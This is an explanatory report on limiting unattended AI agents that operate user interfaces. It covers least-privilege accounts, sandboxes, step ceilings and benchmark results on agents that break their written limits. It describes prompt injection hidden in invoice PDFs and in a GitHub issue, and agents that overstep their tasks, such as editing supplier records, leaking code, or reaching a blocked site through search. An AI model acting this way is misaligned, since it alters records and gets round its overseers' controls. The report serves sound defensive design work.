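# Least-privilege accounts, disposable sandboxes and step ceilings for unattended AI agents that operate user interfaces

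## What is an unattended agent that works through a user interface, and what can go wrong?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software roughly as a person does, by reading the screen and sending clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. Companies use them for data entry, invoice processing and similar office work. Microsoft made them generally available in May 2026 in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents (*New and improved*, 2026). Many now run on a schedule with nobody watching, so a mistake can go unnoticed in a company's records for hours or weeks. Three safeguards limit the damage without relying on the model to behave well: an account with few rights, a virtual machine that lasts for one run, and a hard cap on the number of actions.

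### The loop

The model controls the machine only through an ordinary program called the harness. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer guide for running the company's Claude models this way, describes a run as follows.

1. The harness sends the model the task in plain language, with a list of operations the model may request. Anthropic's list has 17, including taking a screenshot, clicking at a given pixel, typing, scrolling and waiting.
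2. The model replies with one or more requests, for instance a left click at a certain point followed by a screenshot.
3. The harness carries out the requests in order. If one fails it skips the rest, because later actions usually depend on earlier ones: typed text goes wherever the last click put the cursor.
4. The harness sends back the results, normally with a fresh screenshot, and the model replies again.
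5. The loop stops when the model replies without requesting anything, or when the harness reaches its own limit on the number of rounds.

A turn is one model reply, and an action is one click or keystroke. One turn may contain several actions. Some agents read the interface structure, a machine-readable description of the buttons and fields. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 open-source agent programs. Of these, 58% used screenshots alone, 15% used structure alone and the rest used both.

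The model works from screenshots, so it cannot see anything that changes between the screenshot and the click. The run normally ends when the model stops asking for actions, so only the model judges whether the work is finished. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking.

Agents now operate user interfaces well enough for companies to use them, but they still fail often. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 tasks across desktop, phone and web software, and scored each task by the final state of the files and records, regardless of what the agent reported. The tasks took people about 68 steps on average. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 68.5% of them, compared with 77.3% for people. The leading models beat the human rate on Linux, but even the best results on iOS and macOS were more than 25 percentage points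 below it.

### Why go through the screen at all?

Clicking through menus is a clumsy way for one program to use another. The usual way is an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that a program offers to other programs. Plenty of business software has none. Graebel, which manages employee relocations, receives thousands of requests a year, mostly as free-form emails, and its in-house system had no API. Its agent now reads the emails, checks them against business rules and fills in the system's screens. (Microsoft tells this story as the vendor, and gives no error figures.)

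Companies automated work in user interfaces long before language models, using robotic process automation (RPA). An RPA script performs predefined steps in a fixed order and finds each button by a stored rule or a position on the screen. Microsoft still recommends scripts for stable, high-volume work, and agents where layouts change, inputs vary or the software has no API. When a supplier portal moves its "Submit" button, a script tends to break, while an agent looks for the button in its new place. A script can also keep running but click the wrong element, which Microsoft warns can happen when the screen resolution changes.

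The company gives up predictability. Anyone can read an RPA script and list every step it will take. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an agent has no fixed program to analyse, because it in effect writes new programs as it goes. So nobody can work out from the code which rights the agent will need or use.

### Attended and unattended runs

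An unattended run goes from start to stop with no person watching or approving steps, whereas in an attended run a person shares control, approves steps or can step in. For an unattended run, Power Automate, Microsoft's product for scripted automation, signs in with stored credentials, opens a real Windows session, keeps the screen locked so no one can see the session, and signs out at the end.

Microsoft recommends unattended runs for predictable, repeatable, high-volume work in which an error would do little harm to the business, such as generating reports or moving data between systems. It recommends attended runs for decisions that need judgement and for sensitive operations such as financial transactions. It also describes a hybrid in which the agent gathers and prepares the data, a person approves the result, and the agent finishes the job.

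Suppose a company's accounting program has no API. Each night an agent enters about 40 supplier invoices into it. The agent opens each PDF, copies the supplier, invoice number, date and amount into a form, and saves. It does not pay anyone, although the same program can make payments.

Microsoft's material is mixed on whether an agent should enter invoices unattended. Its FAQ for the Copilot Studio tool rules out financial transactions, but its *Automate web and desktop apps with computer use (preview)* includes a sample task in which the agent copies an invoice from a PDF into a web form and submits it, "no confirmation needed". The two are compatible if recording an invoice does not count as a transaction, since no money moves. But somebody later pays the invoice as recorded, so running the job unattended seems reasonable only if there is an independent check before payment.

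A run is still unattended if the agent can only ask for help. Copilot Studio's agents can pause and email a reviewer when something is unclear. Microsoft cautions that the model's probabilistic behaviour triggers these requests, so the agent may not send one when a person would have wanted it to. It tells customers not to treat the requests as a fail-safe.

### Four ways a run goes wrong

The simplest failure is misreading the screen. The agent types the net amount into the field for the gross, or picks the supplier one row below the right one. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes misunderstanding what is visible from aiming at the right target and missing it. Both errors leave the ledger equally wrong, but the distinction is useful for whoever has to fix the agent.

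Some failures come from the harness, and a better model would not prevent them. Shao and colleagues describe a desktop agent that typed a WhatsApp message correctly and then clicked where the "Send" button appeared to be. Its own small status window was covering the button and received the click, so the message was never sent. They confirmed 335 failures of this general sort, in which the agent's picture of the screen didn't match the real screen. Of these, 119 produced wrong behaviour without an error or crash, and such silent failures matter most when nobody is watching. These counts don't measure how often runs fail, because the researchers began with 99 confirmed defects and then searched the other programs for the same mistakes.

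An agent can overreach, meaning exceed the scope of its task, even when no attacker is involved and nothing on the screen is wrong. Suppose an agent whose job is to enter invoices receives one from a supplier who is not yet in the accounting program. It creates a new supplier record, including bank details, because that is the shortest way to enter the invoice. A clerk might do the same, but would probably ask someone first. Anthropic lists "unexpected actions to solve problems" among the tool's limitations, and Microsoft attributes unintended actions to ambiguous instructions and unexpected screen content. Researchers have also measured how often agents cross explicit limits in their instructions.

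Prompt injection does involve an attacker, who places text in content the agent will read in order to redirect it. In the invoice case, the attacker could use small grey type at the foot of a PDF to tell the agent that the supplier's bank account has changed and that it should update the record before entering the invoice. Anyone who can send the company an invoice can try this. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude will sometimes follow commands found in a webpage or an image even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

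Training a model to ignore all such text would not work, because some of it is legitimate. Christodorescu and colleagues note that agents often need to pick up instructions as they work, for example from a tool's documentation. An invoice may also contain a harmless instruction, such as to quote an order number with the payment. Anthropic adds classifiers, separate programs that scan screenshots for suspected injections and steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. An unattended agent has no user to check with, and Anthropic itself says this protection is poorly suited to runs without a human in the loop.

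Some runs never finish. Suppose the accounting program shows a "session expired" box, and the agent clicks "Save", sees the form still open, and keeps clicking "Save" until morning. A person watching would stop this within a minute or two. Shao and colleagues found missing or faulty progress checks in 65% of the programs they studied, more than any other defect. The repetition runs up the bill for the model, which is the reason Anthropic gives for limiting the loop. It is worse if saving did work and the screenshot was out of date, because every repetition then enters the same invoice again.

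### What a logged-in session gives the agent

The severity of these failures depends on the blast radius, which is the most damage a run could do with its access. For an agent that works through the screen, the blast radius usually extends far beyond the task.

An accounting program checks which account has logged in, but it has no way to check who or what is moving the mouse. If the finance manager sets up the invoice agent with her own login, the agent can do whatever she can, including deleting entries, changing suppliers' bank details, approving payments and exporting the customer list, even though its task needs only one form. Microsoft promotes its tool as able to use any app or website a person can use, a claim repeated in Microsoft's *Configure where computer use runs*. That range makes the tool attractive, but it also increases the damage the tool could do.

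With an API, a developer can often issue a key that allows only a few commands. A screen session has no equivalent, and the harness can't easily provide one because it receives only a request to click at a certain pixel. The same click might save a draft or release a payment, depending on what the program is showing. Christodorescu and colleagues call it "non-sensical" to write security rules at the level of clicks and keystrokes. Copilot Studio lets a company restrict an agent to named websites and applications (by default it may operate any of them). Such a list can keep the invoice agent out of the manager's webmail, but not out of the payments screen, which is inside the accounting program.

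Other logged-in sessions on the machine increase the risk further. Christodorescu and colleagues analyse an attack on Operator, an OpenAI browser agent, in which text planted in a GitHub issue sent the agent to a settings page on another site. The user was already logged in there, so the attacker needed no password. The agent then copied personal details from the settings page into a page the attacker controlled.

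Microsoft warns that if an author shares a Copilot Studio agent without changing the default setting, anyone who uses the agent acts with the author's access on the machine the agent operates.

### Least privilege and the three safeguards

The standard answer in computer security is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer had published an earlier version in 1974, in an overview of security in Multics, an early time-sharing system. Levchenko was still teaching the principle from the original page in 2017, in *CSE 127*, a computer security course at the University of California San Diego.

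They wrote that least privilege primarily limits the damage from an accident or error, which suits agents rather well. Nobody has to predict the mistake or decide whether a misread screen or a malicious PDF caused it. If the agent's account cannot change bank details, those details are safe in either case.

A companion principle in the same paper, complete mediation, requires a check of authority on every access to every object. A prompt-level instruction, which is a sentence in the agent's instructions such as "never edit supplier records", doesn't meet this requirement because the model may not follow it. An enforced permission is a check by software outside the model, which blocks a forbidden action even if the model attempts it. Christodorescu and colleagues explain the difference in terms of an attacker, who can exploit the 1% of cases left by a guard that correctly refuses 99% of the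 time.

They also point out that a general assistant needs different privileges for each request, and no one has a dependable way to work these out from a request in plain English. This is a much smaller problem for the invoice agent, which does the same job every night, so a person can work out the necessary rights once and write them down. Least privilege is therefore easiest to apply to the repetitive work that Microsoft recommends for unattended runs.

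Vendors already sell some of the parts. In Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents* (2026), each agent has an identity of its own, separate from any employee's in the audit logs, and checks out a cloud-hosted PC for a task and then returns it. In general terms the three safeguards are these:

- A least-privilege service account is a login that belongs to the agent and to no person, with its own log entries and only the rights in the target system (here the accounting program) that the task requires.
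- A disposable sandbox is an isolated container or virtual machine that the operator creates or resets for one run and wipes afterwards.
- A step ceiling is a hard limit on actions or turns, at which the harness ends the run even if the model is still asking for more.

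## How reliably do agents keep to limits written in their instructions?

The easiest way to limit the invoice agent is to tell it what not to do. An instruction such as "never edit supplier records" is free, needs no help from the IT department and works with any program. Agents usually obey such instructions, but in published tests they broke written limits in anywhere from 0% to 85% of cases. The rate depended on the model, where the rule appeared in the text the model was reading, and whether the agent could see the facts it needed to apply the rule.

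Almost all of this evidence comes from agents that call tools (named commands that a program offers to the model, such as "send email") or type commands into a terminal. Computer-use agents read their rules the same way, so the general pattern should carry over to them, but the percentages may not. They may well do worse, because a click, unlike a tool call, has no name that the model can compare with its rules.

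### Limits that nobody wrote down

Most instructions leave most limits unstated. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a test of how well agents infer these limits. It is based on 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had asked for. For each case, the test lists the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the job, and the specific actions that fall outside the job. In one case, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but on the way it posts a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account.

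They turned the 44 cases into 286 tasks in ten fields, including finance and office work, by varying the setting, the stakes and the source of temptation. No access control stopped an agent from overstepping, but it could finish every task without doing so. They ran each task with four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Another model judged the results, and a human checker agreed with 97 of 100 of its verdicts on scope.

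The agents took at least one out-of-scope action in 19.2% of runs. The best configuration overstepped in 10.5% and the worst in 26.6%.

Across the 24 configurations, the correlation between completing tasks and overstepping was zero. GLM 5.3 finished about 95% of its tasks, yet its configurations had the three highest rates of finishing a task while overstepping. More reasoning made almost no difference to overstepping overall (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high), although GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped somewhat less with more effort and Claude Sonnet 5 somewhat more.

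In 87 pairs of matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than under pressure from malicious text (17.6%). Ordinary pressure might be an urgent-looking item next to the real task, an old instruction that no longer applies, or a proper procedure that takes more steps than a shortcut. The invoice agent that creates a missing supplier record to get an invoice entered faces this kind of pressure, and screening incoming PDFs for attacks would not reduce it.

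Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. That seems too strong, because they built the tasks from known failures and put a temptation into each, and nobody knows what share of ordinary office tasks contains one. Other features of the test lower the figure. It counts only actions the researchers listed in advance, and it stops every run at 35 turns or about five minutes, much shorter than an overnight run of 40 invoices.

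Consistency across runs also matters for a nightly job. When the researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in each configuration, the agent finished within its authority all three times in 63.6% of cases and overstepped at least once in 24.3%.

The simulated user in these tests answered questions but never volunteered a warning. Agents that asked a question before finishing overstepped less often than those that didn't (14.0% against 21.6%). The benefit of asking may be smaller than this gap suggests, because careful runs may also contain more questions. In 214 of the 313 runs with both a question and an out-of-scope action, the agent asked only after it had overstepped. An unattended agent has no one to ask, so it loses any benefit that asking provides.

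*SNARE* (2026) reports a very similar figure for coding agents, which overstepped in 19.51% of harmless tasks over 10,000 runs. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because the *SNARE* scenarios are designed to elicit overreach, and a designer can raise or lower the rate by making the temptation stronger or weaker.

### What changes when someone writes the limit down

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a written limit. Its benchmark generator, OverEager-Gen, produces harmless programming chores that each contain a trap. One asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds some rubbish and the only copy of a company's production passwords. The researchers gave agents the same chores in two versions, which differed only in whether the prompt included a statement of what the agent was allowed to touch.

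On 76 paired tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, stating the scope in the instructions prevented most overreach. The overreach rate fell from 17.1% to zero with GLM-4.6 as the underlying model, from 15.8% to 3.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 21.1% to 3.9% with MiniMax-M2.7.

This is the best evidence that written limits work, but the size of the effect is unstable. The researchers chose the 76 chores by hand. Their full set of 500 also randomly varied the phrasing, the clutter in the folder and other features. In that set, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. A repeat of the MiniMax test without the text gave 6.6% instead of 21.1%. Human checkers also reviewed a sample of 50 runs and rejected about a quarter of the automatic judge's findings of overreach. The rejected findings all came from one type of scenario.

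Qu and colleagues found that the harness, the software around the model, made more difference than the model itself. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but in only 1.1% inside OpenHands, an open-source harness that they describe as asking before it continues. Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenHands and found almost no difference between harnesses, with averages from 18.1% to 19.7%. The two studies used different tasks and settings, so the low rate in the first probably came from asking before continuing rather than from using OpenHands.

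Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, compared a written rule with an enforced one. Each model saw between 71 and 182 tools, some of which belonged to its job and some of which did not. Uppala wrote 200 requests for which the most relevant tool was a forbidden one. Some of them hinted at the forbidden operation, for example, and others claimed senior authority. There were three conditions. The model had no rule, or a prompt listing every permitted tool and forbidding the rest, or a tool list from which a separate program had already removed the forbidden ones. The models chose a forbidden tool in these shares of requests:

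| Model | No rule | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

In the experiment, the models with no rule had no guidance on which tools they could use, so they picked the tool that fitted the request. Their high figures therefore do not show disobedience, although the paper's abstract presents them as violations of explicit instructions.

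Any model would score zero under this design, because a model cannot choose a tool that is missing from its list, and the separate program checked each call again in case a model named a hidden tool anyway. But the zeros cover only what the policy forbids, so an agent allowed to issue refunds could still refund the wrong customer. The check also fails if somebody has put a tool in the wrong category.

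The middle column probably overstates how often these models would break the rule in normal use, because Uppala set the interface to require a tool call every time. The model could not decline, ask a question or reply in words. If no permitted tool suited the request, the model could follow the rule only by calling an irrelevant tool.

Uppala also ran a version with free choice, using 100 different requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the list in its prompt, Haiku made no tool call in 99% of them, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Haiku's result may partly reflect a general tendency to avoid tools, since it completed only 19.3% of 140 legitimate requests under the same conditions. The paper does not report how many of the calls Qwen and Llama made went to forbidden tools. The experiment is good evidence that a list in a prompt is weaker than a filter, but its percentages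 are a poor guide to current agents, because all three models are small and companies would normally give office work to stronger ones.

### Rules that depend on facts the agent cannot see

Sometimes an agent breaks a rule it is trying to follow because it can't see that the rule applies. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) introduces PhantomPolicy, a test of this problem with 60 risky and 60 harmless office requests, mostly about email and shared files. In one risky request, an employee asks the agent to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. HR has temporarily put a document about staffing and pay there under the bland title "Team Reference Sheet". Only HR and management may see the document, but nothing the agent can read shows this.

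Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic each handled the 60 risky requests, first without any policy in their instructions and then with the general rules added to the prompt. Adding the rules reduced the number of runs that broke company policy from 286 of 300 to 122 of 300. The improvement varied widely between models. With the rules in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still broke them in 25% of its risky cases and GPT-5.4 nano in 85%.

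To follow a rule such as "share HR documents only with HR", an agent needs to know which documents are HR documents and who works in HR. If those facts are in a database that the agent never sees, even a perfectly obedient agent can only guess from names or refuse whenever it is unsure.

The drop to 122 probably came from agents guessing and refusing, since the rules gave them no new facts about particular files or people. The benchmark doesn't measure how much useful work the refusals prevented, because Wu and Gong counted a harmless request as safe if the agent broke no rule, even when it refused the request. The prompt told the agents to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which presumably raised the violation rate in both conditions.

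The invoice agent could easily run into this. Suppose its instructions include "do not enter invoices from suppliers on hold", but the accounting program shows the hold only on the supplier's record, which the agent has no reason to open. Rewording the rule would not help. The company has to put the hold where the agent will see it, or have the accounting program check for a hold when an invoice is saved.

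Software outside the model also needs the relevant facts to detect violations. Wu and Gong wrote a checker with access to the company's full records, and it classified 93% of runs correctly. In a separate simulation, they randomly deleted half of the entries in those records, including people and documents, and the share of violations the checker caught fell from 100% to about 52%.

### What users complain about

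*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) draws on reports from real users rather than situations invented for a benchmark. Its data are 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, mainly about programming. A language model picked out 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling delegated work badly. In 13.0% of them, the agent had ignored an explicit instruction. The only more common complaint was that the agent kept running without making progress (15.4%). Another 7.5% of the complaints were about an agent acting outside its task.

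These shares of complaints don't measure how often agents disobey, because hardly anyone posts about an instruction that the agent followed. Mittal and colleagues showed descriptions of each failure to 73 experienced users and found no relation between how often Reddit users mentioned a failure and how many of the 73 had encountered it.

The category that includes ignored instructions and abandoned plans fell from 31% to 21% of complaints over the 18 months. The researchers suggest that models may have become better at following instructions. That is plausible, but the growth in complaints about endless runs and wasted resources would also have lowered the category's share.

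Users also expected the most serious failures, such as an agent bypassing a security control, to be the hardest to notice, which is a problem for unattended runs. Among users who had experienced a failure, the most common long-term remedy was to rewrite the instructions (36% of the remedies they described). People who had only imagined the failure were more likely to favor changing the agent's permissions.

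### Why a written rule gives way

The rule and the task both reach the model as text, and sometimes it cannot satisfy both. An agent told to "enter every invoice" and "never edit supplier records" cannot follow both instructions when an invoice arrives from a new supplier. Uppala suggests that training rewards models for completing tasks and so makes them more likely to choose the relevant but forbidden tool, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

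There is some evidence that agents that use a screen also tend to act when they shouldn't. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) studies instructions that contradict themselves or what is on the screen, so that the right response is to stop. Agents that did well on ordinary tasks often carried on regardless. An operator can remove some of these conflicts by stating in the instructions what to do in such cases, for example "if the supplier is missing, skip the invoice and list it in the report".

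An agent can lose track of a rule during a long run. The model's context, which is the text it can read at once, is limited in length and holds both the instructions and the history of the run. When the history grows too long, many harnesses replace the older part with a short summary, a step called compaction. A summary that mainly covers the state of the task may leave out a rule given at the start.

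*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the effect in seven models with tool-calling tasks such as sending email or making purchases. No model broke the rule while it was in view. After one summary, they broke it in 30% of runs, with rates from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. The violation rate was 38% when the summary left the rule out and zero when the rule was kept.

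Violations rose most for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, where they increased by 50 points. They rose by only 6 points for rules against things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as wiping a production database. "Never edit supplier records" is the kind of rule that is more likely to be broken, because editing a supplier is a normal thing to do in an accounting program.

Chen deliberately made the summaries very short, so 30% is towards the high end. Raising the limit from 15 words to 300 cut violations from 28% to 7%. Putting the rule in the system message, which holds standing instructions that many harnesses don't summarize, worked even better and eliminated violations. Repeating the rule after each summary also eliminated them, and added only about 47 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Both fixes are easy, and anyone running an agent through a long list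 of invoices should use at least one, because nearly every turn adds a screenshot to the history and the context may fill quickly.

Agents may also follow rules less reliably over time, even when the rules are still in their context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave 12 models a long debugging job with three requirements and five prohibitions. At turn 16, Mistral Large 3 still included a required incident number every time, but its compliance with a ban on bullet points had fallen to 33%, from 73% at turn 5. Two other models showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B followed nearly all its rules throughout.

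It is unclear how far this applies to a ban on editing records. All eight of Gamage's rules concerned formatting, most of the models are now old, and the models read the rules in a file at turn 2, not in the system message. Chen found no such fading in GLM-5.1, but used a history of only about 5,900 tokens, compared with up to 35,000 in Gamage's trials. If the split holds for office work, a supervisor could not infer from a neatly completed report that the agent had also respected its prohibitions. Phrasing a prohibition as something to do, such as "send every new supplier to the review list", might help, but nobody seems to have tested that.

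The model receives the company's rules and text written by outsiders, such as the small print on a supplier's invoice, in the same stream. Developers try to detect hostile text, label it as data or train models to give it less weight. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that all these methods add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none of its own. The agency recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into misusing the authority it has been given.

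Agents that operate graphical interfaces seem especially exposed to attack. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's own test results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The attacks never worked in a restricted programming environment, but in a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of success rose with further attempts.

### What instructions are still good for

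Newer models do better against prompt injection attacks. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. They did not succeed in any of 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6.

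A model that gets better at resisting attackers may still overstep its limits under ordinary pressure. In AuthorizationBench, the same Sonnet 5 model overstepped in 17.2% of the matched runs with malicious text and in 25.1% of those with ordinary pressure. A company that upgrades its model can expect fewer hijacked runs, but the agent may still take shortcuts.

Written rules reduce violations, and under good conditions they reduce them a lot. Chen's models did what the rule forbids in 47% of runs without the rule, and in none of the 189 runs with the rule in view. A short, clear rule that the agent can see, with all the facts it needs, is worth having. But zero failures in 189 runs is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of roughly 1 in 60, so an agent that faced the same situation every night could fail about six times a year.

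Some limits can only be written as instructions. An accounting program can check whether an account may create invoices, but not whether an invoice looks odd for that supplier and should stay in draft, or whether the agent is using a permitted function for the purpose its owner intended. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to send a list of performance dates to a booking agent, and the agent also sends the venue, the city and the ticket tier. The human checker thought this went beyond the request, but the AI judge did not. No permission setting could have settled this, because the answer depends on what the user meant by "dates".

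The accounting program should enforce every limit on the invoice agent that it can, and the prompt should cover the rest. For example, the account's permissions should block edits to supplier records, while the rule to leave doubtful invoices in draft belongs in the prompt. The prompt should also state the ban on editing supplier records, so that the agent wastes fewer turns trying.

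## What changes when the target system itself refuses the action?

Suppose the invoice agent uses a browser-based accounting program and logs in with its own account, which can create invoices but not change suppliers. One night the agent reads in a PDF that a supplier has a new bank account, and acts on it. It opens the supplier's record, types the new number and clicks "Save".

1. The browser turns the click into a request in HTTP, the protocol between browsers and web servers. The request names the operation and the record, and contains the new account number.
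2. The browser attaches the session cookie, a string of characters that the server issued at login. The server uses it to identify the account.
3. The server looks up the account's rights and finds no right to change suppliers.
4. The server refuses, usually with the error code 403 ("Forbidden"), and leaves the record as it was. The agent sees an error message in its next screenshot.

The server allows or refuses the action based only on the account, the operation and the record. It never receives the PDF, the agent's instructions or its reasoning. Neither a more persuasive PDF nor repeated clicks on "Save" would help the attacker.

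*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with an agent that calls tools. A user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one calendar invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The task authorized the agent only to read the calendar, so the software refuses both the salary lookup and the email without having to recognize the invitation as malicious.

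The check protects the supplier record only if the server performs it on every request, as Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of complete mediation requires. Checking only at login or when the program draws its menus leaves later requests unchecked. The rule also applies when rights change, so if an administrator withdraws a right at midnight, the agent's next request should fail. However, some programs copy the rights into the session at login and use that copy until the session ends.

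The check should also refuse any action that nobody has expressly allowed. If an administrator forgets to grant a right the agent needs, the run fails and somebody notices in the morning. If the account starts with every right and the administrator forgets to remove one, no run fails, so the company may not find out until the agent has used it.

### Where a limit can sit

A company could put the limit "never edit supplier records" in at least five places. (In the table, a tool proxy is a program that sits between the model and its tools and passes requests on.)

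| Place | What it can see | What it can miss | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The task and everything else the model reads | Any case in which the model does not follow it | Whoever writes the instructions; hostile text may also override it |
| Classifier | Screenshots, text or proposed actions | Attacks and mistakes that it misjudges | The vendor or the agent's operator |
| Harness or tool proxy | Each action the model requests | What a click will do; anything that goes around the harness | The agent's developer or operator |
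| Operating system and network | Programs, files and network destinations | Which operation happens inside a permitted program | The IT department |
| Target system | The account, the operation and the record | Why the agent wants the change | The program's administrator, within the roles it offers |

The last column holds only if the agent cannot change the settings. An agent with administrator rights on its own machine could turn off the operating system's restrictions, and one that can write to the harness's configuration file could edit its own limits.

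A classifier can catch problems that no permission covers, such as a strange invoice, but it will sometimes be wrong. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper about such monitors, stresses that they may misjudge whether a rule applies and that the actions they allow may be irreversible. The paper can therefore offer only conditional guarantees, which either take the monitor's judgements as given or bound the risk under stated statistical assumptions. Christodorescu and colleagues add that engineers can formally verify some conventional security checks, but nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy.

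Asking a person is a good control when the software requires it. In Copilot Studio, the model decides when to ask, so an instruction such as "ask before changing a supplier" is only part of the prompt. Microsoft states that these requests for human supervision do not guarantee enforcement of a customer's own rules, and it recommends restricted environments, least-privilege accounts and allowlists as additional controls.

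The harness is in a better position to refuse an action, because every action the model requests passes through it. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes one harness, openJiuwen, that can refuse a call before it reaches the machine. This works well for limiting the use of a named tool or the number of steps, but badly for limiting clicks.

Even rules about which websites an agent may visit are hard to enforce at the level of individual browser actions. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary experiment in which a browser agent was blocked from navigating directly to Hacker News. The agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. Blocking that route as well would not solve the problem, because nobody can list every sequence of clicks that leads to a page.

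Copilot Studio's allowlist has a related gap. According to Microsoft's preview documentation, the list stops the model from acting on unlisted websites and applications but does not stop it from opening them. If the list contains only microsoft.com and the Edge browser, the agent can still open Bing from Edge's search bar, but its attempts to click or type there fail.

That stops the agent from filling in a form on an unlisted site. But an open page can still do harm, since the agent may read hostile instructions there and follow them back in the accounting program. Data can also leak through a web address, because whatever the agent types into a search bar goes to the search company. Microsoft separately recommends browser policies that limit which sites Edge may visit, and Application Control, a Windows feature that limits which programs may run. These work better for keeping the agent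 off a site altogether.

The operating system and the network cannot protect the supplier record, because creating an invoice and changing the supplier's bank account happen in the same program, at the same network address, and normally inside the same encrypted connection.

The target system can tell the two operations apart, but it has little information about the task. In Surapani and colleagues' salary email example, the email service receives a valid login and an outside recipient. Without further information, it must either refuse all outside mail or send this message. Software that follows the whole workflow could detect that the request came from a calendar invitation, but if the agent bypasses that software, only a check at the service will still refuse the request. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers, which seems right, though their evidence is a worked example,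 not an experiment.

### One effect, several routes

The supplier form is only one way to change a bank account number. The accounting program may also accept a spreadsheet import, and the IT department may have a command-line tool or direct access to the database. Many agents could use more than one of these. openJiuwen, for instance, gives the model a command line as well as the screen, and its agent uses code when the result belongs in a file.

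*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) studies this problem using the example of an agent that has permission to give someone read access to one code repository. A guard checks the dialog box for granting access, but a command reaches the same stored data without passing the guard, so the agent can use the command to take actions the guard would have blocked on the screen.

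They define 12 families of effects, including deleting a document, sending a message, recording a ledger entry and granting access. An agent can produce each of them through five interfaces: the screen, a command line, an API, a script, and a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, which uses a standard way to connect models to tools. This gives 60 routes, and a guard on one route leaves the other four for that effect open.

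Their protocol checks each action twice:

1. An adapter translates the action into a standard description with ten fields, including who is acting, the operation, the record and the recipient. A click on "Grant access" and the equivalent command should give the same description.
2. In the prepare step, the software compares the description with what the agent may do and with what it has already done. It also reads the current state of the record. If everything is in order, it issues a ticket that is good for one use.
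3. In the commit step, the software translates the action again and compares it with the ticket and with the record as it now stands. If anything relevant has changed, it refuses. Otherwise it makes the change and uses up the ticket in a single operation.
4. The system that stores the data returns a receipt. If no valid receipt arrives, the software reports the outcome as indeterminate, because the change may have gone through.

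The second check is there to catch changes made after approval. For example, somebody might point the same name at a different record or withdraw the agent's authority. A ticket is also valid for only one route. An agent that prepares an action on the screen and then switches to the command line has to start again, because the command may fill in different default values.

Comparing the action with the agent's history catches harm that no single step reveals. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential document and to send outside email, but not to send out what it read. The protocol labels the document when the agent reads it, and the label remains when the agent switches interfaces.

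Zhu and Wang tested the full protocol and weaker designs against 1,732 scenarios. A guard on one interface handled 576 of them (33.3%) correctly. Having no guard would do almost as well, because 480 of the scenarios were legitimate actions that should go ahead. A single policy shared by all the interfaces handled 1,440 correctly and failed on the 292 that involved a switch of route, a change in the record after approval, or a harmful combination of permitted steps. The full protocol handled all 1,732 correctly.

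The perfect score shows that the program matches its specification. Zhu and Wang generated the scenarios themselves to cover the failures the protocol addresses, so the percentages depend on the mix of scenarios and do not predict how often a real guard would fail. They ran a reference model with simulated records, not in a working product, and have not released the code.

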